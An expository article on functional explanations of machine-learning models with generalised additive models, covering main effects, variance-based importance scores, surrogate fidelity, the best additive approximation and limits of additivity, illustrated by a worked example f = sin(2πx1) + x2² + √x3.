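# Functional explanations with generalised additive models: recovering the form of how outputs depend on inputs

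## What is a functional explanation, and what is a generalised additive model?

A functional explanation of a machine-learning model states the mathematical form of the relationship between something in the model's input and its output. An example is "predicted rent rises with the square root of floor area"; "predicted rent depends on floor area" would not be enough, because it doesn't give the form. Functional explanations usually come from generalised additive models (GAMs). A GAM represents an output as a sum of curves, one per input, so a reader can plot each curve separately and may recognise it as a familiar function.

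Training a model means adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs fit a set of examples. The numbers then stay fixed, and the model is a function that takes input values and returns an output value. Anyone who can run the model can query it, which means choosing an input and recording the output, without knowing what happens in between. *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) assumes only this access and no knowledge of the model's architecture.

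The output here is always a single number, such as a price, a probability or a score. If a model produces something richer, like a paragraph of text, one first has to pick a number to explain, perhaps the probability of one particular word. A factor is the thing whose effect the explanation describes: either a raw input variable or a meaningful quantity computed from the input, as body-mass index is from height and weight. A function family is a set of functions that share a form and differ only in their constants. All the functions a·sin(bx + c) + d, for instance, make up the sine family. A functional explanation says how the output depends on a factor and, where it can, names the family. (Philosophers of science use the same phrase for an account of the role a part plays in a system, which is the sense in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (2024). The sense here is the mathematical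 one.)

Take a small invented model as the running example:

f = sin(2πx1) + x2² + √x3

Its three inputs are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. As x1 goes from 0 to 1, the first term, a sine, rises to 1 at x1 = 0.25, falls through 0 at 0.5 to −1 at 0.75, and returns to 0. The second term rises from 0 to 1, slowly at first and then more steeply, reaching only 0.25 when x2 is 0.5. The third term also rises from 0 to 1, but it rises steeply at first and then more slowly, reaching 0.5 when x3 is 0.25. The sine term accounts for most of the variation in f.

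### Three claims of rising strength

Someone who can query f but has never seen its formula might make any of three claims about x3. The weakest is that the output depends on x3. A stronger one is that the dependence follows a particular curve, steep near 0 and flatter towards 1. The strongest is that this curve belongs to a particular family, the square-root functions.

A single pair of queries can be enough to establish the weakest claim, if the two inputs differ only in x3 and give different outputs. Recovering the curve takes more work but gives more information. In *Learning Global Additive Explanations for Neural Nets Using Model Distillation*, Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018) contrast the curve with the importance scores common in the field. A score is one number per input, whereas a curve gives the input's contribution at every value it can take. They point out that one can compute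 a score from the curve. The reverse is impossible because countless curves share the same score.

Scores and curves can also disagree completely. *Null importance* (2026) gives an example from tumour classification. One microRNA measurement scored high on two methods that look for a statistical link with tumour type after allowing for all the other measurements, yet the model's average prediction barely moved as that measurement changed. For the protein beta-catenin, one of the two methods found no such link, yet the predicted probabilities swung rapidly between zero and one. These results are compatible because the methods test for a link in the data while the curve describes the model, so a reader cannot infer the curve from the score.

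Statisticians have long used smooth curves to identify families of functions. In *Generalized Additive Models*, Hastie and Tibshirani (1986) studied 306 patients after breast-cancer surgery. Without assuming a formula, they fitted smooth curves for how five-year survival varied with age, year of operation and the number of lymph nodes with cancer. Landwehr, Pregibon and Shoemaker had already proposed a formula for the same data, whose terms included a cubic polynomial in age, a straight line in year and the logarithm of one plus the number of nodes. Hastie and Tibshirani plotted these terms over their curves and found them very similar, which supported the families in the earlier formula.

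Hastie and Tibshirani's heart-transplant example was less conclusive. The smooth curve for 157 patients showed risk staying about constant up to age 45 and then rising sharply. A quadratic curve showed risk falling at first and rising later, though they thought the fall might be misleading. The two curves fitted about equally well, and there was too little data to choose between them. Calling the effect of age quadratic would have implied an early drop in risk that the data did not clearly support.

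A named function is more compact than a plotted curve, since a square root needs only one or two constants and a curve needs a whole table of values. It also gives predictions for inputs nobody has queried. If the third term of f really is √x3, then it must equal 2 at x3 = 4, whereas a curve measured between 0 and 1 gives no value there.

*Shape Arithmetic Expressions* (2024) makes explicit that a one-variable function within a model can be either a curve shown as a plot or a named function such as sine. To build such a model, one first chooses a set of one-variable functions. If the set includes flexible curves, the resulting model has to be read from plots, whereas a set with only sine, cosine, exponential and logarithm gives an ordinary formula.

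### The formula of a generalised additive model

A GAM has the form

g(E[y]) = β + f1(x1) + f2(x2) + … + fd(xd)

The d inputs are x1 to xd. The outcome is y, and E[y] is its average among cases with those input values. β is a constant. Each fj is a shape function, which depends only on xj and which people usually show as a curve. The link function g is a fixed transformation of the output, and the curves add up on the transformed scale.

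Trevor Hastie and Robert Tibshirani introduced generalised additive models in their 1986 paper. Standard regression models of the time gave each input a straight-line effect, βj·xj. Hastie and Tibshirani replaced this with a smooth function whose shape is estimated from the data. Additive models, which sum such functions, had existed for a few years, and "generalised" refers to extending them to outcomes such as yes-or-no events and survival times.

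The link function is needed because a sum of curves can be any number, while a probability must stay between 0 and 1. For yes-or-no outcomes, Hastie and Tibshirani therefore let the curves add up to the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), which can take any value. Adding 1 to the log-odds raises a probability of 0.50 to about 0.73, but raises 0.95 only to about 0.98. A factor with a straight-line effect on the log-odds thus has no straight-line effect on the probability, so a description of an effect as "linear" should say which scale it refers to. In the running example, the link is the identity function, so the curves add up to f itself.

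A GAM's outputs do not fix the height of each curve, since adding 5 to f1 everywhere and subtracting 5 from f2 everywhere leaves the outputs unchanged. The usual convention is to shift each curve until its average is zero and let β absorb the difference. *Neural Additive Models* (Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues, 2020), which covers GAMs that use a small neural network to compute each curve, also gives practical reasons for this convention. The sign of a centred curve's value shows whether it pushes the prediction above or below the baseline, and one can delete a whole curve without biasing the predictions.

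In the running example, x2² averages 1/3, √x3 averages 2/3, and the sine already averages zero. Centring gives β = 1, f1 = sin(2πx1), f2 = x2² − 1/3 and f3 = √x3 − 2/3. This shifts the square and the root by constants, which does not change the family either curve belongs to.

### Main effects and interactions

Now suppose the formula of f is hidden, and someone wants the curve for x2 from queries alone. They fix x2 at 0.5, draw x1 and x3 at random many times, and average the outputs, which gives about 0.92. Drawing x2 at random too gives an overall average of 1. The difference, about −0.08, is the main effect of x2 at 0.5, and it agrees with 0.5² − 1/3. Repeating this at other values of x2 traces out the whole curve. In symbols, the main effect of factor xj is

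E[f | xj] − E[f]

or the average output with xj held at a given value, minus the average output overall.

The recipe relies on independent inputs. If x1 tended to be high whenever x2 was high, the average over cases with a given x2 would mix the effects of the two inputs.

The interaction is what remains of the output after subtracting the constant and the main effects. With independent inputs, it is the part that no sum of one-variable functions can express. The running example has no interaction because it is already such a sum. In general, interactions cannot be identified by looking for products in a formula, because a product can also contain main effects. Christoph Molnar's textbook chapter *Functional Decomposition* gives the example f = x1·x2, where both inputs are positive and independent. The output rises with x1 whatever the value of x2, so x1 has an effect of its own. If both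 inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, the main effects are the straight lines x1/2 − 1/4 and x2/2 − 1/4, and the interaction is the remainder, (x1 − 1/2)(x2 − 1/2).

A full decomposition of this sort has one term for every subset of the inputs, so ten inputs give 1,024 terms. A GAM keeps eleven of them, the constant and the ten main effects.

### Predictor or surrogate

People use GAMs in two quite different ways, and the same plot deserves a different kind of trust in each.

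In one, the GAM is the predictor: it learns from data and sets the credit score or estimates the patient's risk. Its curves are what Agarwal and colleagues call "an exact description" of how the model computes a prediction, because the model only adds up the curves and undoes the link. A GAM that predicts well enough can therefore be used without a black box that needs explaining. Using a GAM need not mean losing much accuracy. Doohan, Kook and Burke (2026), in *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications*, gathered 143 papers that had compared the two kinds of model on 430 datasets in all, and found that neither consistently performed better, although neural networks tended to do better on larger datasets and with more inputs.

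In the other use, a different model makes the predictions and the GAM is a surrogate, a simpler model fitted to that model's outputs to explain it. Tan and colleagues trained neural networks, recorded their outputs on a set of inputs, and fitted GAMs to those outputs instead of the true answers. They then measured each GAM's accuracy, which is how well it predicts the true answers, and its fidelity, which is how closely it reproduces the network's outputs. Fidelity is the measure that matters for an explanation. A common measure of fidelity is R², the share of the variance in the network's outputs that the surrogate reproduces, with 1 for a perfect match. If fidelity is low, the surrogate's curves may be smooth and plausible but fail to describe how the network behaves.

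One of their experiments shows that a surrogate's curves describe the network it imitates. They trained a network to predict pneumonia outcomes from measurements that experts had divided into bins, so it could not distinguish two breathing rates in the same bin. The surrogate GAM received the original measurements, but its curves for breathing rate and blood oxygen still showed the expected intervals. Those intervals came from the network and its training data. A doctor who took them for physiology would have drawn a false conclusion about lungs, even though the curves described the network accurately.

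### Factors have to mean something

GAMs are interpretable only if their inputs are, as Agarwal and colleagues concede in a footnote, so a GAM doesn't help a reader who doesn't know what x3 is. *The Need for Interpretable Features* (Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that helped social workers decide which reports of possible child abuse to investigate. It was a linear regression, about as simple as models get, with more than 400 inputs that people had chosen by hand and labelled in plain language. Most of the users' confusion and distrust still came from the inputs, one of which read "role of child is sibling is FALSE".

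What counts as meaningful also depends on the reader. In online education, Zytek and colleagues found that instructors did best with broad concepts such as participation, which combined several raw measurements. Security analysts looking for infected computers, by contrast, got more from the raw network logs than from the summary statistics the model used, because they knew the logs and could act on them.

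The choice of factor also determines which name is correct in a functional explanation. Suppose x3 in the running example is the area of a square plot of land. The output then rises with the square root of the area and linearly with the length of the plot's side. Both statements are true of the same model, so a name like "square root" is incomplete without the factor it refers to.

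## What does finding a dependence leave unsaid?

Many methods can establish that a model's output depends on an input, and most also measure the strength of the dependence as a number. Common examples are correlation, mutual information, permutation importance and Sobol indices. These measure different things, but none gives the form of the dependence, and only correlation gives its direction.

### What the four numbers measure

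The usual version of correlation measures how closely the output follows a straight line in the input. It is 1 or −1 for a perfect line and 0 when the two are independent. *A review on global sensitivity analysis methods* (Iooss and Lemaître, 2014) describes it as a measure of linearity. In the running example, f = sin(2πx1) + x2² + √x3, the correlation with the output is 0.36 for x2 and 0.29 for x3. The square gets steeper and the root gets flatter, but between 0 and 1 both are close enough to a straight line that their correlations are similar. The output falls as x1 goes from 0.25 to 0.75 and rises over the other half of the range, but the correlation for x1 is −0.69, which suggests only the fall.

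Mutual information measures how much knowing the input reduces uncertainty about the output. It is zero only if the two are independent, so it detects dependences of any shape, including those that correlation misses. *Correlation and variable importance in random forests* (Gregorutti, Michel and Saint-Pierre, 2013) mentions correlation and mutual information as classical criteria for ranking variables. However, mutual information stays the same under any one-to-one relabelling of the input, such as replacing x2 with 1 − x2. This replacement turns a rising curve into a falling one, so the value of mutual information can't show whether the output rises or falls with the input.

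Permutation importance measures how much a model's prediction error grows when the values of one input are shuffled among the cases, which breaks that input's link with the outcome and the other inputs. Leo Breiman introduced the measure together with random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. Gregorutti and colleagues proved that if the outcome is a sum of one-variable functions plus noise, the permutation importance of an input is twice the variance of its function. The factor of two arises because shuffling replaces each value with an unrelated one, and the average squared difference between two independent draws is twice their variance.

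Sobol indices divide up the variance of the output itself. Sobol′ (2001), in *Global sensitivity indices for nonlinear mathematical models and their Monte Carlo estimates*, showed how to compute them efficiently by random sampling, even for rather complex models. The first-order index of an input is the variance of its main effect divided by the variance of the output:

Sj = Var(E[f | xj]) / Var(f)

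With independent inputs, the variances of the main effects and interactions add up to the variance of the output, so each index is a share of the total. The running example has no interactions, which leaves three variances to compute:

- The sine averages zero and its square averages 1/2, so its variance is 1/2.
- The square of x2² is x2⁴, which averages 1/5. Subtracting the squared mean, 1/9, gives 4/45.
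- The square of √x3 is x3, which averages 1/2. Subtracting the squared mean, 4/9, gives 1/18.

The total is 29/45, or about 0.64, and the shares are about 0.78, 0.14 and 0.09.

Permutation importance and Sobol indices can disagree in practice because permutation importance concerns the accuracy of the predictions, while Sobol indices concern how much the predictions vary. *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2025) calls these risk and sensitivity. A model's predictions may vary with an input that does nothing to make them more accurate. If f's own outputs serve as the truth, though, the two measures carry the same information. *Trees, forests, and impurity-based variable importance* (2020) argues more generally that, for a sum of one-variable functions with independent inputs, any measure that splits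 up the explained variance must give each input the variance of its function. Switching to another measure of this kind would therefore add no information.

### One share, many curves

Now replace x2² in the running example with T(x2)², where

T(x) = 1 − |2x − 1|

T rises linearly from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 0.5, then falls linearly back to 0 at x = 1. T(x) is at most t when x is below t/2 or above 1 − t/2, and these two intervals have a total length of t. So if x2 is uniform between 0 and 1, T(x2) is too. T(x2)² therefore has the same distribution as x2², with mean 1/3 and variance 4/45.

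| Term | Shape from 0 to 1 | Correlation with output | Permutation importance | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sin(2πx1) | up, down, up | −0.69 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| √x3 | rising, flattening | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| x2² | rising, steepening | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| T(x2)², in place of x2² | hump, peak at 0.5 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.14 |

The mutual information between x2 and the output doesn't change either, since x2 affects the output only through this term and the term's values are distributed as before. A histogram of the model's outputs would also look the same, even though the curve has changed from a rising one to a hump. The correlation falls to zero because the hump is symmetric, so the rise on the left cancels the fall on the right.

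Applying T repeatedly adds humps but leaves the share at 0.14. T(T(x2))² has two humps, and another application of T gives four. Someone who knows only the share can't tell these functions from the original square.

An input's correlation with the output and its share of the variance can together show a little more than either alone. A zero correlation with a share of 0.14 rules out a straight line. For x1, the squared correlation is 0.47, which is the share of variance a straight line in x1 could account for. The full share is 0.78, so about 0.30 must come from the curve's departures from that line. A user could conclude that the curve is far from straight, but not that it is a sine.

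Iooss and Lemaître analysed a flood model that computes the cost of a dyke protecting industrial buildings. A higher dyke reduces the costs tied to flooding and maintenance. Construction costs the same for any height up to 8 metres, and more for each metre above that. In a straight-line analysis, the height of the dyke, which ranged from 7 to 9 metres, accounted for 0.00 of the variance in cost. Its first-order Sobol index was 12.5%. The Sobol index corrects a serious mistake, since the height clearly does matter, but neither number shows the change at 8 metres, which an engineer choosing a height would want to know about.

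Computing scores for combinations of inputs doesn't remove the problem. König, Günther and von Luxburg (2024), in *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution*, compare the outcome X1 + X2, with independent inputs, to the outcome X1 + X2 + √6·X1·X2, with inputs that have a correlation of 0.5. In both cases, each input alone explains half the variance and the pair explains all of it. Each set of inputs therefore gets the same score for both outcomes, although only the second formula contains a product.

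Variance shares also depend on the range of the inputs, which the analyst often has to choose. If x2 in the original f ran from 0 to 2 instead of 0 to 1, the variance of x2² would be sixteen times as large and its share would rise from 0.14 to 0.72, though the function would still be a square. *Functional ANOVA with Multiple Distributions* (Borgonovo, Morris and Plischke, 2018) cites a study of a simulation model called WARM in which uncertainty about the input distributions changed which variables ranked as most important in 22% of cases. The paper also shows that trends are less sensitive than rankings to the choice of distribution. If a model's output never falls as an input rises, that input's main-effect curve never falls either, whichever of the candidate distributions one assumes.

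### What the form is good for

The most direct use of a form is to predict the effect of a change. Raising x2 from 0.7 to 0.9 increases the output by 0.32 under x2² but decreases it by 0.32 under T(x2)². Because x2 has the same variance share in both models, that share alone cannot show which way the output will move. The form also shows where the effect of an input changes direction. Under T(x2)², raising x2 increases the output up to the peak at 0.5 and decreases it beyond that.

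Engineers have long treated the form of a dependence as a separate question from the importance of the input. Borgonovo and colleagues recommend first-order Sobol indices for deciding which uncertain input to measure more precisely first, and main-effect curves for determining whether raising an input raises or lowers the output. *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice* (Francom and Nachtsheim, 2025) lists the ability to visualise effects among the things to consider when choosing a method. In its worked example, a model of the stress in a material under strain, one of ten uncertain parameters accounted for about 70% of the variation by itself. Only the plotted curve showed that raising this parameter lowered the stress, and that the effect was nonlinear.

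Francom and Nachtsheim also computed the delta index, which compares whole distributions of the output instead of variances. It gives no curve, and it changed the ranking of the parameters, moving a different one into second place. More elaborate scores can thus change the order of importance without saying anything about shape. (Shapley values, another family of scores, are a partial exception: when computed case by case, they can be plotted against the input.)

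These uses are central to explanation on the philosopher James Woodward's account, which holds that an explanation answers what-if-things-had-been-different questions and is deeper the more of them it answers. The questions concern interventions, which are changes to one variable that affect the outcome only through that variable. *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II* (Hitchcock and Woodward, 2003) illustrates the difference in depth with the electric field near a charged wire. Saying that the wire's charge density caused the field answers one such question, because it implies that the field would have been different with a different density. Coulomb's law gives the field for each other density, so an explanation that uses it is deeper.

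The generalisation need not be a law of nature. Hitchcock and Woodward also discuss a rough formula in which a plant's height is a multiple of the water it gets, plus a multiple of the fertiliser, plus an error. They count it as explanatory, if only minimally, because it shows roughly how much taller the plant would have been with more water. A main-effect curve gives the same kind of information about a model. Woodward also allows, in *Explanation*, that graphs and diagrams can convey such information, so the account doesn't require a formula. By this standard, most of the gain comes from moving from a score to a curve, and naming the curve's form adds answers mainly where nobody has measured the curve.

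Querying a model closely fits the idea of an intervention, because one can set x2 to any value and leave the other inputs alone. Statistics computed from existing data are a poor substitute. Woodward discusses the philosopher Wesley Salmon's example of a barometer whose reading correlates with storms because both depend on atmospheric pressure. Other causal structures, including one in which the barometer causes changes in pressure, would produce the same statistical pattern. Similarly, if a model computes its output from x1 alone, but x2 tracks x1 in the data, x2 will have a high correlation and high mutual information with the output even though changing x2 has no effect. Permutation importance gives the correct result here, because shuffling an input the model ignores doesn't change its error.

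Philosophers disagree about whether the form of a dependence belongs in an explanation. David Lewis held that to explain an event is to give information about its causal history, and that the general law connecting cause and effect is not part of that information. On this view, "x2 influenced the output" would already explain a model's output, and the curve would only be evidence for it. Hitchcock and Woodward reply that Lewis needs the law to say why some explanations are deeper than others. They add that his later theory of causation, in which a range of changes to the cause must go with changes to the effect, comes very close to their own view. Their reply seems right for anyone who wants to act on an explanation. If the aim is only to settle what mattered in a past decision, Lewis's weaker standard may be enough.

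### The risk in extrapolating

A named function also gives predictions beyond the range of the data, but these can be wrong. For example, a model's second term might equal x2² up to x2 = 1 and stay at 1 from there on. Every query between 0 and 1 would fit the square, but at x2 = 3 the square predicts 9 and the term is 1. This can realistically happen with a decision tree, because its output is constant beyond its last split.

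Hitchcock and Woodward address this limit by judging a generalisation partly by its range of invariance, the set of interventions under which it holds. Galileo's law of free fall, for example, relates the height of a drop to the square of the time it takes. It works near the ground but fails for drops from heights that are large compared with the radius of the earth. They also require a generalisation to hold throughout some neighbourhood of the actual values. An oscillating formula can match Galileo's law at any finite list of heights and be wrong everywhere in between, and they don't count such a formula as explanatory at all.

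A functional explanation should therefore give a range along with the name of the function. Queries can support the claim "The output rises with the square of x2 for x2 between 0 and 1." Without the range, the claim is much broader, though often still easy to check by querying the model at, say, x2 = 3. Even if the square holds there, the query only shows how the model behaves, and its outputs may still not match the world in a region where it had no training data.

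### When detection is enough

Some tasks don't require knowing the form of a dependence. The clearest case is screening, which aims to find the few inputs that deserve closer study in a model with dozens, most of them probably unimportant. The Morris method does this by changing one input at a time from random starting points and recording the size and spread of the resulting changes. For the flood model, which has eight inputs, Iooss and Lemaître needed 45 runs to find that three had no influence on either of the outputs they studied. Estimating a single Sobol index to within 10% can take 10,000 runs. For Francom and Nachtsheim's material model, 44 runs pointed to the same three leading parameters as their far more computationally demanding analyses.

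Khorrami Chokami and Rabitti (2024), in *An exact game-theoretic variable importance index for generalized additive models*, tested screening on simulated data with 150 inputs. Only four affected the outcome, through a sine, a square, a straight line and an exponential. They fitted a GAM and dropped every input whose share of the variance, computed in a way that allows for correlated inputs, was under 1%. This left exactly the right four inputs at each of the four levels of correlation they tried. Significance tests on the same models also flagged inputs that had no effect. The screening rule did not use the fact that one of the four functions was a sine. The result did depend on the threshold, and at 5% the rule dropped the sine input every time.

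Noise makes the choice of threshold harder, because the estimated index of an unused input is rarely exactly zero. *Scalable extensions to given-data Sobol' index estimators* (2025) estimates the noise level from the negative estimates in a large batch, since a true variance share can't be negative, and treats anything below four times that level as indistinguishable from zero. The choice of queries also affects which inputs pass the threshold. In a test with 20 inputs, 12 of them only weakly influential, *Space-Filling One-Factor-At-A-Time Designs* (2026) reports that two existing ways of spreading out the queries left many of the weak inputs above the cut-off, while designs that changed one input at a time mostly put them below it.

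The other task is to check that a model doesn't use a forbidden input, such as an applicant's sex in a credit decision. One pair of queries that differ only in the applicant's sex can prove that it does. An auditor can look for use across the whole range of cases by estimating the total Sobol index, which adds up the shares of every effect the input takes part in, including interactions. *A new paradigm for global sensitivity analysis* (2024) states that, with independent inputs, the total index is zero if and only if the function doesn't depend on the input.

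The total index is a safer way to detect a dependence than the main-effect curves. In the product (x1 − 1/2)(x2 − 1/2), with both inputs uniform between 0 and 1, both curves are flat. Someone who looked only at the curves would conclude that the model used neither input, yet each input has a total index of 1. The total index also doesn't require a list of candidate families or the assumption that the model is a sum of curves.

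An auditor should still set a stricter threshold than an engineer who is simplifying a model, because a rule that penalises one applicant in a thousand for their sex may contribute far less than 1% of the variance. *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (2017) notes that fixing one input also affects any inputs correlated with it, and that one can leave an input out only if two versions of its total index are both zero. A credit model that never reads an applicant's sex can pass the query test and still produce different average scores for men and women, because it reads their occupation.

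## Why approximate a model by a sum of one-variable functions?

There are four reasons to use GAMs in functional explanations. People can draw a one-variable function and often recognise it. In a sum, the curve for one input stays the same whatever values the other inputs take. If the inputs are independent, the main effects form the best additive approximation to the model in squared error. Additive functions also take far less data to learn than unrestricted ones. These reasons don't imply that trained models are additive, and many aren't.

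### One-variable functions are easy to recognise

On a plot of a one-variable function, a reader can see where it rises, levels off or repeats, and can draw a candidate such as a square root over it. A function of two variables needs a surface or a heatmap, which is harder to compare with a candidate. *Functional Decomposition* notes that components with more than two inputs are difficult even to visualise. Tables don't help much either, because at 20 values per input, a table for one input has 20 entries and a table for three has 8,000.

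One-variable functions are also easier to name. Most people who have studied some mathematics recognise lines, squares, roots, exponentials, logarithms and sines by sight, while the familiar functions of two variables are mostly products and ratios. However, a GAM trained on real data can easily produce a curve that no short formula matches, such as a rise with two bumps.

### Only sums give each factor a single curve

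In the running example, f = sin(2πx1) + x2² + √x3, raising x2 from 0.7 to 0.9 adds 0.32 to the output whatever x1 and x3 are. For the product x1·x2, the same change adds 0.02 when x1 is 0.1 and 0.18 when x1 is 0.9, so a plot of the effect of x2 would need a different line for every value of x1.

Sums of one-variable functions are the only functions for which the effect of changing an input never depends on the other inputs. If f has this property and its inputs move one at a time from 0 to x1, x2 and x3, each move changes the output by an amount that depends only on the input that moved. The final output is therefore f(0, 0, 0) plus a function of x1, a function of x2 and a function of x3. So anyone who wants one curve per input that holds whatever the other inputs are needs an additive function. *Marginal integration M-estimators for additive models* (2015) lists the ability to interpret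 each effect independently among the advantages that additive models share with linear regression.

Whether a model is additive depends on the scale of its output. Body-mass index is weight divided by the square of height, so an extra kilogram raises it more for a short person than for a tall one. But its logarithm is a sum, log(weight) − 2·log(height). A GAM with a logarithmic link function can therefore represent body-mass index exactly, using one logarithmic curve for weight and one for height. Another link is worth trying before concluding that a model isn't additive.

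### The main effects are the closest sum

If a model isn't additive on any convenient scale, one can still look for the sum of one-variable functions closest to it. *Additive Regression and Other Nonparametric Models* (Stone, 1985) defines the closest sum as the one with the smallest average squared difference from the original function, with each one-variable function averaging zero. If the original function is additive, the approximation equals it.

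When the inputs are independent, this approximation is made up of the main effects. To see why, write mj(xj) for the main effect E[f | xj] − E[f], and let

A = E[f] + m1(x1) + … + md(xd)

r = f − A

At every fixed value of xj, the remainder r = f − A averages zero over the other inputs. The average of f is E[f] + mj(xj), by the definition of a main effect. The average of A is the same, because the other main effects average zero and independence means that fixing xj doesn't change this.

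At any given value of xj, a function h(xj) is constant and r averages zero, so E[r·h(xj)] = 0. The same holds for sums of such functions, so E[r·h] = 0 for every additive function h. In other words, r is orthogonal, or perpendicular, to the additive functions.

Finally, let g be any additive function that someone proposes instead of A. Since f − g = r + (A − g), and A − g is additive, the cross term vanishes when we square and average:

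E[(f − g)²] = E[r²] + E[(A − g)²]

The last term is never negative and is zero only if g equals A, so no other sum can approximate f better. The equation is Pythagoras's theorem applied to functions. A is the projection of f onto the additive functions, just as the point on a floor nearest to an object above it is the point directly below.

For the product x1·x2, with both inputs uniform between 0 and 1, the closest sum of one-variable functions is x1/2 + x2/2 − 1/4. The product has a variance of 7/144, of which the interaction accounts for 1/144, so this sum has an R² of 6/7, or about 0.86. Plotting the effect of each input with the other held at 1 instead gives two lines with slope 1. Adding those lines and shifting the result to match the product's average of 1/4 gives x1 + x2 − 3/4, which has a mean squared error of 7/144, the same as always predicting 1/4.

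The first step of the proof assumes that the inputs are independent. If they are correlated, a closest sum still exists, but averaging no longer gives it, and one has to solve for all the curves together. Which sum is closest also depends on how the inputs are distributed, and even the closest sum may approximate the model poorly. For example, the closest sum to (x1 − 1/2)(x2 − 1/2) is the constant 0, which has an R² of 0.

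Statisticians often use additive models knowing that they may miss part of the function. *Nonparametric regression penalizing deviations from additivity* describes the philosophy of additive modelling as estimating the additive part of a function without assuming that the whole function is additive. It also warns that neglecting the non-additive part can cause serious bias.

### Sums need much less data

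Most methods for learning a function without assuming a formula estimate its value at a point from nearby observations. These become scarce as the number of inputs grows, a problem called the curse of dimensionality. A window covering a tenth of each input's range contains about a tenth of the data when there is one input, but only about one observation in ten billion when there are ten.

Stone's results put numbers on it. Let n be the number of noisy observations, d the number of inputs and p the smoothness of the function, which is roughly the number of derivatives it has. For an unrestricted function, the best achievable squared error shrinks like

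n^(−2p/(2p+d))

For an additive function it shrinks like

n^(−2p/(2p+1))

The second rate is the same as for a single input, however many inputs there are. Jirak, Meister and Rohde (2026), in *Asymptotic equivalence for nonparametric additive regression*, point out that the slow rate for unrestricted functions is the best possible, so improving on it requires assuming more about the function. They also proved that when the inputs are pairwise independent, learning an additive function from a large sample is equivalent to solving separate one-input problems and estimating a constant.

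Stone, Hansen and colleagues (1997) showed in *Polynomial Splines and Their Tensor Products in Extended Linear Modeling* that the convergence rate in intermediate cases depends on the largest number of inputs in any one term. The table applies their rate to ten inputs with p = 2, ignoring constants.

| Most inputs in any one term | Squared error shrinks like | Observations for an error of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
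| 1 (additive) | n^(−4/5) | 316 |
| 2 | n^(−2/3) | 1,000 |
| 3 | n^(−4/7) | 3,162 |
| 10 (unrestricted) | n^(−2/7) | 10,000,000 |

The constants matter in practice. If the errors of ten curves add up, each curve needs an error of 0.001, which takes about 5,600 observations instead of 316, still far fewer than ten million. A more serious limitation is that the additive estimate approaches the closest sum, which may not be the function itself. For the product x1·x2, no amount of data will raise the estimate's R² above 0.86.

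Stone's rates also assume noisy data, whereas a surrogate is fitted to a model's outputs, which usually have no noise. If the model is exactly additive, one can recover its curves by varying one input at a time from a baseline. With ten inputs and 20 values of each, this takes 191 queries, while a full grid would take about ten trillion. If the model isn't additive, its interactions scatter the outputs around the curves much as noise would. The argument that additive models need less data therefore still applies to surrogates, but the figures in the table don't apply directly.

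### What other kinds of model can name

A linear model is even easier to fit, but it can only show the output's dependence on each input as a straight line. The best linear approximation to the running example has an R² of 0.68, yet it describes the output as falling by 1.9 for each unit of x1, although the sine rises across half of x1's range.

A decision tree splits the inputs into regions with yes-or-no questions and gives one output per region, so it can only represent steps. Four equal steps reproduce 92% of the variance of x2². The tree does not contain the square itself, though a reader might guess it from the steps. A single tree also has to repeat the steps of one input within every step of the others. With four steps per input, a tree needs 64 regions for three inputs and over a million for ten, while a sum needs only 40 step heights for ten. Lists of if-then rules are also limited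 to steps, unless their conclusions contain formulas.

In *Multivariate Adaptive Regression Splines*, Friedman proposed a compromise called MARS, which builds a model from bent lines and their products. It can produce continuous functions where a tree produces jumps. If the user forbids products, the model is additive.

At the other extreme, symbolic regression searches for a formula of any shape. It could in principle return the running example exactly, or a product, or a sine of a ratio. The search is difficult because there are so many possible formulas. With three inputs and only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, there are more than 31 million ways to write a formula with five operations, though many are equivalent. The running example also needs constants, roots and sines, which increase the number further. Even an accurate formula may be too long to read.

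| Model class | Forms it can name | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | Straight lines | Misses every bend |
| Tree or rule list | Steps | Number of regions multiplies with the inputs |
| GAM | Any one-variable function | Misses interactions |
| Unrestricted formula | Anything in its set of operations | Very large search |

GAMs suit the task because one can first fit the curves without choosing a family of functions for any of them, then look for a formula for each curve separately. Searching for a formula in one variable is much easier than searching for one in ten.

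### Räz on what makes a model interpretable

In *ML interpretability*, the philosopher Tim Räz (2024) examines why people find simple models easy to understand. He limits the question to understanding the function that a trained model computes, leaving aside how the model computes it and whether the function is true of the world. On his account, understanding a function means grasping it, for instance by working out what would happen if an input changed or by anticipating its behaviour from a picture.

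Räz finds that people understand linear models and decision trees in different ways. A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results, so a given change in an input has the same effect everywhere. Knowing how the model behaves around one point is therefore enough to know how it behaves at all others. With a tree, the output in one region implies nothing about the output in the next, and people understand the model through its division of the inputs into regions, which a short sequence of questions describes. Constants are the only functions that belong to both classes, so he doubts that any single mathematical property makes models interpretable.

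On this analysis, GAMs keep part of what makes linear models easy to understand. The contributions still add up, so a reader can understand the overall form first and then study each plot separately. But a GAM barely restricts the shape of its curves, so the reader can no longer infer a whole curve from a small piece of it. Räz suggests that the bent lines in MARS may be easier to understand than the smooth curves in a GAM, though MARS also allows interactions. He identifies four things that affect interpretability: the number of inputs, the size of the model, the complexity of the one-variable functions, and the interactions. A GAM removes only the interactions.

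A GAM replaces a linear model's lines with curves, which are harder to describe. Identifying each curve as a named function, such as a logarithm, recovers much of the lost simplicity, because a few constants then specify the curve. This doesn't reduce the number of inputs, so a GAM with 400 named curves would still be hard to understand, even if each curve were simple.

### Is the additive class natural?

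GAMs are a natural class for approximating a model when we want one curve per factor, but not every model is close to a GAM.

Neural networks are universal approximators: with enough units, they can come as close as one likes to any continuous function on a bounded region. Additive functions can't, and the product x1·x2 is enough to prove it. For any additive function g, the combination

g(1, 1) − g(1, 0) − g(0, 1) + g(0, 0)

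is zero, because every term cancels. For the product it is 1. The errors of g at the four corners must make up this difference, so at least one of them must be 1/4 or more. Using more flexible curves doesn't reduce this error at all.

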